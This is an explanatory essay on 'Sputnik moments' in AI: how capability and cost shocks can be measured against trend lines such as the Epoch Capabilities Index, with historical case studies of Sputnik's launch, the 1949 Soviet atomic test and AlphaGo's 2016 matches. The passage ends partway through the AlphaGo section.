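# Sputnik moments in AI: sudden capability and cost shocks, and whether they can be forecast

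## What a Sputnik moment is and how surprise can be measured

A Sputnik moment is an event after which many people suddenly revise what they think a technology, or a rival who has it, can do. The name comes from the satellite the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. In artificial intelligence, the event is usually the release of a new model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025, and six days later the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", which is the best-known use of the phrase.

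Andreessen's six-word post leaves unclear exactly what had happened. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025), published in the magazine *Fortune* the next morning, combined several answers: China had caught up with the United States, R1 was cheaper to train and run, and investors were about to mark down the chipmaker Nvidia by more than 10%. Any of these could be true without the others, so it helps to name them separately.

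A capability shock is a release that can do markedly more than the earlier trend implied for its date. A cost shock is a release that reaches a familiar level of capability far more cheaply than the earlier trend implied. An expectation shock is a sudden, large change in beliefs, prices or policy after a release, even if the release was close to the trend. A Sputnik moment strictly requires only an expectation shock, which concerns the people watching a technology rather than the technology itself. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), from Andreessen's own firm, describes the original Sputnik this way, saying that the satellite "didn't do much" except beep, and that the beeps woke the United States up.

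Huw Roberts defines the phrase more strictly in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He reserves it for a case in which a rival actually surpasses American capabilities, and he denies that DeepSeek had done so. He describes one way this could happen slowly, with Chinese firms putting cheap models to better practical use, the benefits compounding, and Americans noticing only gradually. Under the looser definition, that would be a real gap but not a Sputnik moment. Chinese state media dislike the phrase for another reason. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributes it to a "Cold War mentality" among Western analysts.

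### Jumps and surprises

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity to well above the level extrapolated from its past trend. Its size is the time the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. Surprise is the difference between what happened and what a particular person expected, so a discontinuity and surprise can each occur without the other.

| | Most observers expected it | Most observers did not expect it |
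|---|---|---|
| **Well above trend** | A laboratory has said for months that it is training a much larger model, and the model turns out about as good as its size suggested | A new method lifts scores without warning |
| **On or below trend** | A routine new version | People who never looked at the trend meet its latest point |

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes a "forecastability test" for the field as a whole. Under this test, AI is developing as earlier technologies did as long as simple scaling models keep predicting performance, and abrupt failures of prediction across many domains would be evidence of a rupture. The test concerns the rows of the table. AI could pass it every year and still fill the right-hand column, because passing only requires that somebody could have made the forecast.

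"Most observers" also groups together people with very different expectations. A model's developers know its scores before anyone else does. Specialist forecasters may have written down a probability, and investors have made bets that imply some expectation, even if they couldn't state it. Officials may have ignored a briefing, and much of the public has no prior expectation. In the DeepSeek case, Roberts notes in his RUSI commentary that Western companies already knew and had experimented with many of the techniques. By his account, the stock market had not priced in the lower need for computing power or the strength of the Chinese competition.

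Surprises also differ in what people failed to predict, which might be the level a model reached, the date, who built it, or how others reacted. A forecaster could correctly predict that a cheap model of a given quality would appear in a given quarter, but assume that an American company would build it and so miss the part that mattered to US policymakers. Another could predict everything about the model and still lose money by misjudging how share prices would react. Calling a release a surprise therefore means little without specifying who was surprised and by what. The claim also needs evidence from before the event, such as a dated forecast, a price or a policy paper, because people's memories of what they expected are unreliable.

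### Compute, efficiency and benchmarks

To say how far a release stood from the trend, one needs a trend. Two quantities lie behind most of them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. More compute, together with more data and a larger model, improves performance in a fairly regular way, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises as methods improve. The two multiply: a developer who has four times last year's compute, and methods that need only a third as much of it, is in roughly the position of someone with twelve times the compute and last year's methods. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

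A developer can use a gain in efficiency to build a better model for the same money or an equally good model for less, so the same advance in method can produce either a capability shock or a cost shock. Cost also depends on the price of each operation. Hetzner reports that Aravind Srinivas, a founder of the AI company Perplexity, praised DeepSeek for halving its compute requirements by handling numbers in a more compact format. A compact format makes each operation cheaper, though, and does not reduce the number of operations. The reported cost also depends on which expenses a developer counts. The figure that circulated for DeepSeek's training left out hardware, labour and experiments.

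Capability is harder to measure than operations. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and are hard to tell apart. A benchmark that is too hard also fails to distinguish between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

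Their remedy, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is to join many benchmarks end to end. Suppose models A and B both take an easy test, and models B and C both take a hard one. B's two results give an idea of how much harder the second test is, and that puts A and C on one scale even though they never took the same test. The index does this with 41 benchmarks at once, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and with every overlap it can find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

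$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how fast the score changes around that point, so a startling jump on a steep benchmark can reflect ordinary progress on the index. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

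The formula doesn't fix a zero or a unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so the roughly straight-line rise in the best scores over time is a finding. It still depends on the shape of the formula, because a different curve could stretch one end of the scale and bend the line.

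A single number also cannot fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues concede, but they argue that it works tolerably well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted capability and difficulty values account for about 81% of the variation in scores. The capability values also correlate strongly (R² = 0.85) with time horizon, a separate measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The correlation is reassuring, but less than it would be if the two measures were fully independent, because both draw heavily on the kinds of task that developers train their models to do.

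### Months ahead of trend

With a scale and a trend line, the size of a jump is one division:

$$\text{months ahead} = 12 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{trend value on the release date}}{\text{trend's rise per year}}$$

If the index rises 15 points a year and a model scores 5 points above the trend line, the model is 4 months ahead. If the trend then doubles to 30 points a year, the same 5 points equal 2 months. Faster general progress makes a jump of a given size smaller when measured in months, even though users get the same improvement.

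Dividing a model's lead over the trend by the trend's yearly rise gives the lead in years, because the units cancel. Ho and colleagues, for example, used a scale on which the frontier (the best performance by any model at a given date) rose 0.55 units a year. Quantities that grow or shrink by a constant factor have to be put on a log scale first. If time horizons double every four months, a model with twice the horizon the trend implies is four months ahead. Cost shocks work the same way. If the price of a given capability falls to a third each year, a release at a ninth of the trend price is two years ahead.

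The calculation gives surprisingly small numbers for real releases. In data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on a day when the trend line was at 150.1. Thirteen models set the records that define this trend, and the one furthest above the line, OpenAI's o1, was about a month and a half ahead. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 when the line was at about 142.3, which put it roughly two months behind.

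The line was fitted to those thirteen models, so they are expected to lie close to it. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, is almost six points wide, or about five months of progress. For a record-setting model released that month, Epoch AI's 90% prediction band extends a little over 4.6 points above the line. A single release would therefore have to score roughly five points above the line, or about four months ahead of it, to stand out from ordinary scatter.

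The more serious problem is hindsight. The trend line includes models from 2026, which nobody could have used in January 2025. Only two record-setting reasoning models existed when R1 came out, too few to fit a reliable trend. A line fitted afterwards is the right way to test whether the technology jumped, but whether a well-informed person should have been surprised depends on the line they could have drawn the day before the release.

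### Choices that change the answer

Two careful analysts can measure how surprising the same release was and disagree by half a year, usually because they made different choices about the metric, the start of the trend, the release date or the models to include.

Metrics differ even on whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth, which was built from WeirdML. WeirdML may not show acceleration because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted, or because there was too little early data to detect a change. Results can also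 differ within one metric, depending on the success rate required. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks it completes half the time, and on or slightly below the trend for tasks it completes 80% of the time.

Somebody still has to choose what goes into a composite index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) splits the ECI by subject and finds the pattern in its title across most generations of Anthropic's models. Zvi's *AI #195* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's rival index.

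The start of the trend can matter more than the metric. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Five points above the trend line equal seven and a half months of progress at the old rate and four at the new one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger effect on Anthropic's own version of the index. The company's estimated speed-up is 1.86-fold if the new trend begins at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it begins at Opus 4.6. A trend also cannot show whether its own first point was a jump. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning begins at GPT-4, and scores from before 2023 are too uncertain to show whether GPT-4 was one.

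A model's release date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI dated Grok-3 mini, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to 9 April 2025 in one table and to 24 June 2025 in a later one. Many models have several defensible dates (the announcement, limited access, general access), and their developers had the models even earlier. The right date depends on whose surprise is being measured.

The last choice is which models to include. Unreleased models can change an estimate noticeably. Globaia, summarising a METR assessment of November 2026, attributes METR's higher figure for the acceleration of progress at Anthropic mainly to newer models that the company had not released. The clearest example is a public model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025, which scored 137.6. It was about four months ahead of Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, but about five months behind the line for reasoning models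 on the same day. The first figure shows whether conventional models were still improving on their predecessors, and the second shows whether GPT-4.5 moved the frontier.

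## Sputnik, 1957: who was warned and who was surprised

The launch of Sputnik surprised most Americans, but almost nobody who had been reading the US government's secret papers. Many of those papers, written before the launch, are now public, so historians can check who expected what without relying on anyone's memory.

### The warnings, 1946 to 1957

The first warning came out of a quarrel between the US Navy and the Army Air Forces. In March 1946 Navy officers proposed a joint satellite programme, and the Army Air Forces staff wanted a paper of their own before the next meeting. According to *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956*, an Air Force history, General Curtis LeMay gave Project RAND, a research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, three weeks to write it. Douglas assigned fifty of its best scientists and engineers to the work.

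*Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship*, a 1946 Douglas Aircraft Company report, concluded that the United States could orbit a 500-pound payload in about five years for about $150 million. Most of the report is engineering, but its introduction also predicts that an American satellite "would inflame the imagination of mankind" and would probably have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb. A better-known sentence describes the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another country launched a satellite first. NASA's *Vanguard*, the official history of the first American satellite programme, credits that sentence to the 1946 report, but RAND's own page on *Preliminary Design* credits it to a follow-on paper that James Lipp wrote nine months later.

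Neither paper led to a satellite. Vannevar Bush, the most influential scientist in the country and chairman of the board that controlled military research, ridiculed both long-range missiles and satellites. In 1948 his board's missile committee withheld funds from the proposal because it saw no military use for it. When the Defense Department mentioned satellite studies in a public report that December, citizens wrote to complain about the waste, and one called the programme a defiance of God's will.

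The American and Soviet governments both announced satellite plans in 1955. According to NASA, Radio Moscow said in January that a launch could be expected fairly soon. The White House briefed reporters on its plan on 28 July. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), the formal text dated 29 July, presented the satellite as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a programme of shared research running from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union then said it would launch satellites for the same programme. Most Americans apparently forgot the subject within weeks, according to NASA's history.

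The American satellite plan, National Security Council paper NSC 5520 of 20 May 1955, predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first country to succeed. The National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957) was a later memorandum to holders of that paper. NSC 5520 also said that people everywhere would see the connection with intercontinental missiles, and that a Soviet first might weaken the will of allied countries to resist communist threats. In an annex, Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to President Eisenhower, wrote that this was a race the country could not afford to lose. The paper and its annex anticipated nearly all of the politics of October 1957 except the size of the reaction at home.

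Eisenhower's administration nevertheless chose the slower rocket. Wernher von Braun's team at the Army wanted to put a small satellite on top of the Redstone missile, which had already flown. The Navy's Vanguard still needed two new stages and could not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army proposed to launch. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, attribute the choice to Eisenhower's priorities. Vanguard was unclassified, carried better instruments and left the ballistic missile programme undisturbed. He also wanted to establish that a satellite may pass over any country, which would help the spy satellites planned for later. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* treats this last motive as the main one. It calls the scientific programme a "fig leaf" for reconnaissance, which would have been unconvincing if von Braun's military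 missile had carried the satellite. Records declassified since then weaken that reading. Donald Quarles, the Pentagon official most closely associated with the reconnaissance plan, argued in August 1955 for an Army rocket carrying a Navy satellite and nearly got his way.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) repeatedly estimated when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. Its *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) was the first formal estimate to give a date. Ryan and Keeley quote the later estimates.

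| Date | Source | Estimate or report |
|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Richard Bissell, CIA | A small satellite "almost certainly feasible" within three years |
| December 1955 | National Intelligence Estimate 11-12-55 | A simple satellite by 1958; one that gathers and transmits scientific data by 1963 |
| January 1956 | CIA's scientific office | Late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviet Union spares no cost |
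| October 1956 | CIA's scientific office | A small satellite with some scientific instruments possible in early 1957 |
| March 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-57 | Capable of a launch in 1957; will probably make a major effort to be first |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, CIA director | Not enough evidence to give a probability for any date |
| 17 July 1957 | A Soviet scientist, as reported to the CIA | "this September or October" |
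| 30 September 1957 | A Soviet scientist in Washington | The satellite is still undergoing tests |

Sputnik went up four days after the last of these, on the closing day of the Washington conference that the scientist was attending.

The analysts forecast the date well. They were less accurate at first about the satellite's capabilities, since the 1955 estimate did not expect one with working scientific instruments until 1963, but they had corrected this a year before the launch. Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no surprise and no intelligence failure, but they were writing in the CIA's own journal, and some of the evidence they quote is less flattering. The agency's post-mortem on the March 1957 estimate found that it contained more educated guesses than hard facts. A review in 1958 pointed out that the analysts had said the Soviet Union *could* orbit a satellite in 1957, but had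 never predicted that it would. The estimate would therefore still have been correct if the Soviet Union had launched nothing that year.

Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, which means knowing that something is coming and roughly when, from tactical warning, which means knowing the day. Eisenhower had strategic warning for years but never had tactical warning. He did not act on the strategic warning because he thought coming second would matter little, and better forecasts of the launch date would not have changed his mind.

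Very few people outside the executive branch had either kind. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said afterwards that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed, but most members heard nothing. The CIA's record of its briefings to the committees in 1956 and 1957 contains no mention of the satellite estimate, although someone may have raised it in an unrecorded session.

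### What the satellite proved about the rocket

According to *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age*, the satellite had crossed the United States twice unnoticed by the time Radio Moscow announced its launch at 1:22 a.m. Moscow time on 5 October. Sputnik was an 83.6 kg aluminium sphere, a little larger than a basketball, with four antennae and a radio that beeped.

The weight was the informative part, for a reason that the 1946 report sets out. A satellite stays up when the pull of gravity exactly supplies the force needed to bend its path into a circle:

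$$mg = \frac{mv^2}{R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt{gR}$$

Here *m* is the satellite's mass, *v* its speed, *R* its distance from the centre of the earth and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The mass cancels, so every satellite in a low orbit needs about the same speed, roughly 17,000 miles an hour. A heavier satellite therefore implies a stronger rocket. The full-sized Vanguard satellite was to weigh about 10 kg, an eighth as much as Sputnik. The Soviet R-7 rocket had around thirty times Vanguard's thrust at liftoff.

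The R-7 was also a missile. Louis Ridenour of Project RAND had pointed out in the 1940s that an intercontinental missile needs a launch speed of 4.4 miles a second and a satellite needs 5.4. Energy rises with the square of speed, so putting a kilogram in orbit takes about 50% more energy than sending it between continents. Anyone who knew this could see that a rocket able to orbit 83.6 kg could send something much heavier to an American city. Sputnik made the Soviet news agency's 26 August claim of a successful intercontinental missile test much more believable. The CIA had told a congressional subcommittee that it could neither confirm nor deny that claim.

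The launch left unproved most of what a missile needs to work as a weapon. A warhead has to survive re-entry, which a satellite does not, and in the August test the R-7's dummy warhead had broken up on its way down. A warhead must also land near its target, whereas a satellite can miss its planned orbit slightly and still circle the Earth. Most importantly, one launch could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had or whether any were standing ready with crews, and in October 1957 none were.

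### October to December

Much of the alarm in the first week came from people who had a reason to raise it. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, called for a special session of Congress and a "missile Czar". On 6 October, *The New York Times* was already reporting complaints from congressmen about cuts to missile spending. Moscow seems to have misjudged the event too. *Pravda* first announced Sputnik in a sober technical notice, reprinted in Nebraska Studies' *Reporting the Space Race*, and gave it a triumphant front page only the next day, after the foreign reaction had come in.

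Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He said that merging the satellite and military programmes could have put an American satellite in orbit already, but would have set back both science and missiles, and that his government had never treated the matter as a race. All of this was true, or at least he believed it, but it persuaded almost nobody. When he promised that the American satellite would deliver more information, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suggested that it might also have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers. Eisenhower's best evidence came from secret U-2 spy plane flights, which indicated that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles, but he would not mention them.

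The National Security Council met the following day and heard briefings on the link between the satellite and Soviet missiles and on the reaction abroad. Eisenhower told it to stick to the existing American satellite programme. By 11 October the CIA's leaders were discussing how to counter press charges of an intelligence failure. William Minshall, a Republican congressman from Ohio, accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", though he was almost certainly not among the few members of Congress it had briefed.

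The public appeared calmer in early polls than in the newspapers. Gallup interviewed people in Washington and Chicago within days of the launch. About half thought Sputnik was a serious blow to American prestige, but a majority still expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. Gallup asked only a handful of questions in two cities, so the results are weak evidence about the whole country, but they don't suggest panic among those interviewed.

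November was worse for Eisenhower than October. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about 508 kg and carried a dog, Laika. The second launch showed that the first had not been luck, and a payload six times as heavy as Sputnik 1 was further evidence of the R-7's power. Eisenhower gave a televised address on 7 November, announcing that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser. Allen Dulles advised him that month to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused. Johnson opened Senate hearings on missiles and satellites on 25 November.

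On 6 December, with reporters watching, the United States tried to launch its own satellite, a test sphere of about 1.5 kg. The Vanguard rocket rose about a metre, lost thrust and exploded. Rockets of that period failed often, and before October almost nobody outside the programme would have cared about the failure of a test vehicle. Eisenhower had meanwhile allowed von Braun's team to prepare a launch after all, and on 31 January 1958 they put up Explorer 1, the first American satellite. Vanguard put up a satellite in March.

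### How much panic was there?

Historians disagree about how spontaneous the alarm was. The historian Walter McDougall wrote that no event since Pearl Harbor had affected public life so much. Ryan and Keeley write that "Americans panicked", although their evidence is almost all about journalists and politicians. The social scientist Donald Michael reviewed the opinion surveys in 1960 and found that the public had been much less disturbed than its leaders claimed. Yanek Mieczkowski, in his 2013 book on Eisenhower and Sputnik, also doubts that the panic was as widespread as commonly believed.

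Michael and McDougall partly disagree about whose reaction counts. The surveys support Michael on what most people felt in the second week of October. McDougall has the better case on whether Washington behaved differently afterwards, since an expectation shock among a few hundred legislators, editors and officials was enough to change that. The surveys do undermine the simple story in which a frightened public forced the government to act. Opposition politicians had been making the case about missiles before October, the armed services wanted larger budgets, and educators wanted federal money. Each group could now point to Sputnik, though in many cases the fear was probably sincere.

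Killian attributed the fear to secrecy. He wrote that the public did not know how much the United States already had in development, so people had nothing to compare Sputnik to.

### What Sputnik caused and what was already coming

Three institutions or laws of 1958 usually appear on the list of Sputnik's consequences, and they owe it different amounts.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later famous for the computer network that preceded the internet, owes the most to Sputnik. Neil McElroy became Secretary of Defense in the week of the launch, proposed a single agency for space and other advanced projects in November, and set it up in February 1958. Rivalry between the military services had obstructed satellite work since 1946, but no such agency was in preparation before October.

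The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) was only partly a result of Sputnik. Eisenhower signed the law creating it on 29 July 1958, and it opened on 1 October. It absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body founded in 1915, along with its roughly 8,000 employees and several laboratories. A civilian satellite programme was also three years old by then. Without Sputnik, the United States would still have launched satellites in 1958, but it probably would not have created a separate agency so quickly or given it so much money over the next decade.

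The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, put roughly a billion dollars over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Its sponsors, Representative Carl Elliott and Senator Lister Hill, had wanted federal aid to education for years, and the administration had been working on a scholarship plan before the launch. Earlier bills had failed because of disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. After Sputnik, the sponsors could present aid to education as a defense measure, which won them the votes to pass it.

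Of the efforts already under way before Sputnik, missile development is the one people most often credit to it. Eisenhower had given the Atlas intercontinental missile the highest national priority in 1955. The State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* records that he extended that status to certain space programmes on 22 January 1958. By March 1959 the Secretary of Defense wanted to remove the Vanguard and Jupiter-C scientific satellites, the US response to Sputnik, from the priority list and add reconnaissance satellites and a manned capsule.

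### The missile gap

Sputnik also cast doubt on some existing forecasts. In 1955 the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union could equip one trained unit with its first intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961. After Sputnik the intelligence agencies rushed out a special estimate, and the committee overseeing them approved its conclusions on 10 December. CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, for a first force of up to ten missiles. Another estimate, which the State Department has published as *National Intelligence Estimate*, replaced it in August 1958 and put Soviet capability at 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

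Such figures led to the belief in a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, but the gap was actually in America's favour. The Soviet military accepted the R-7 into service in January 1960, within the range of dates the CIA had given in 1955, but deployed only a handful because the missile was huge, took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site. Photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead, and by September 1961 the official US estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

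So the estimate from two years before the shock was better than the one from two months after it. Between the two estimates, the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and orbited two satellites, and the analysts were right to raise their opinion of Soviet rocketry. But they mistook evidence of what one rocket could do for evidence of how fast factories would produce hundreds. The new figures, like the earlier satellite estimates, also described what the Soviet Union *could* do. It chose to launch a satellite but chose not to build the R-7 in such large numbers.

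### The Soviet bomb, 1949

Eight years earlier, the Soviet Union had produced a different kind of surprise. American intelligence had no doubt that it was working on an atomic bomb. On 1 July 1949, the CIA estimated that the first bomb would be ready in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, some ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

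The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific on 3 September, and scientists spent more than two weeks confirming what it was. On 20 September, when they had nearly finished, a CIA memorandum repeated the old estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. President Truman told the public about the test three days later.

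Ryan and Keeley note that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb earlier than expected partly because it had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The analysts had based their forecast on how long each step should take a country working alone, and had also underestimated how much uranium Soviet mines could supply. In response to the test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and in April his advisers proposed a huge military build-up in the policy paper NSC 68.

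The 1949 Soviet atomic test was a bigger forecasting miss than Sputnik, because specialists with access to everything the government knew got its date wrong by years, while specialists in 1957 had the year right. Yet people remember Sputnik as the great shock. One likely reason is that Americans learned of the bomb from their own president's calm statement about a test nobody could see, while Moscow boasted about Sputnik, which kept passing overhead.

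### What an AI analogy would need

An AI release can be a Sputnik moment in the loose sense without resembling Sputnik much. A close comparison to Sputnik holds only if several facts about 1957 have parallels in AI.

With Sputnik, the Soviet Union did something no country had done before. AI models from America's rivals have mostly reached a level that an American company had already reached, which is why Huw Roberts would not call DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment.

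Sputnik's weight also supported a short and reliable inference that the same rocket could carry a bomb. Inferring military or economic power from a benchmark score takes more steps, because it depends on the cost of running the model and the willingness of organisations to use it, and it involves a good deal of guesswork. The missile gap is a warning even where the analogy is good. People in 1957 had sound physical grounds for their conclusion about the rocket, but they went wrong as soon as they tried to estimate the Soviet arsenal from it.

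Americans in 1957 could not check whether Eisenhower was right to be calm, because the evidence was in photographs he would not release. The false belief in a missile gap lasted about four years. Anyone can test a publicly released AI model the day it appears, and can download it if the developer publishes its parameters, so a mistaken first reaction should be easier to correct than the missile gap was. But when a company or government announces a capability and withholds the model, outsiders are in roughly the same position as the congressmen the CIA had not briefed.

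## AlphaGo, 2016: a Go program and China's AI policy

AlphaGo is a Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, by most accounts the best player of the previous decade. Two claims about AlphaGo are only partly true. Commentators said that computers had reached this level ten years early, and the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment.

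### The matches and the method

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. AlphaGo first played a professional in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui, three times European champion, in all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. DeepMind announced the result against Fan in January 2016. Press accounts often left out the informal games, Miles Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul from 9 to 15 March and won four games to one.

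A program cannot examine every line of play in Go, because a typical position allows about 250 moves. Since 2006 the best programs had used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves in simulated games and spends more of its time on the moves that are winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, added two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained one to predict the moves of strong human players on the online server KGS, then let a copy improve by playing against itself. Those self-play games supplied the training data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. At each step of a simulation AlphaGo chose the move with roughly the highest value of

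$$Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N}$$

where *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have used the move so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* is a weight. The search therefore begins with moves that look good to the policy network and relies more on results as they accumulate. At the end of each simulated line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of one fast playout to the end of the game.

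### Was it a decade early?

The ten-year estimate comes from DeepMind's own paper, in which Silver and colleagues call beating a professional on a full-sized board "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". They had some basis for this, since Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years to beat a top player.

Other people who knew the field expected it sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. At about the same time, according to the game-AI specialist Alex Champandard, experts at a gathering agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

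Brundage collected these examples after the Fan Hui result to argue that it should have surprised people less. Bowling's and Champandard's are also recollections of conversations, so they are weaker evidence than Yamashita's extrapolation or Coulom's printed remark. Still, the examples show that experts disagreed, and Brundage knew of no rigorous survey that could have established a consensus. The predictions also had different targets. Fan held the second-lowest professional rank, and a program that could beat him might still have been years from beating Lee.

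The record of playing strength is a better test. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* places programs' games against humans on a single scale. Amateur ranks count down to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, and each rank is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker side places before play starts. A top professional counts as 9 dan. The table applies that conversion to some well-known games.

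| Date | Program | Human opponent and handicap | Strength implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals giving 11 stones; won two, lost one | About 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan giving 9 stones; won | About 1 kyu |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida giving 4 stones; won | 5 to 6 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda giving 4 stones; won | 5 to 6 dan |
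| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, no handicap; won 5–0 | At least 6 to 7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, no handicap; won 4–1 | At least 9 dan |

Programs gained about half a stone a year between 1997 and 2008, and more than a stone a year over the next five years. A straight line through the 2008 and 2013 games reaches 9 dan in the spring of 2016, almost exactly when AlphaGo beat Lee. Using the 2014 game instead of the 2013 one moves that date to late 2017. On this measure, AlphaGo was between on time and nearly two years early.

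That is a rough calculation from single games. Wins also give only a lower bound on strength, and AlphaGo may have been much stronger than 9 dan. Brundage, who looked at ranks on KGS, also saw a slowdown before AlphaGo and thought the program was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates a much larger jump, equal to ten years of progress with earlier techniques, and credits it to a new algorithm.

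### Adjusting for hardware and effort

Earlier Go programs had run on far smaller machines than AlphaGo. At one event in November 2014, according to computer-go.info, the programs ran on two-core laptops. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, which do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly.

Brundage compared DeepMind's published ratings for AlphaGo on different machines. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo rated about 2,200 on the Elo scale, only slightly above Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. That configuration may have been no better than an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. The largest configuration, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, rated well over 3,000. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the largest configuration would beat the smaller one about a hundred times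 for each loss, although both ran the same basic method.

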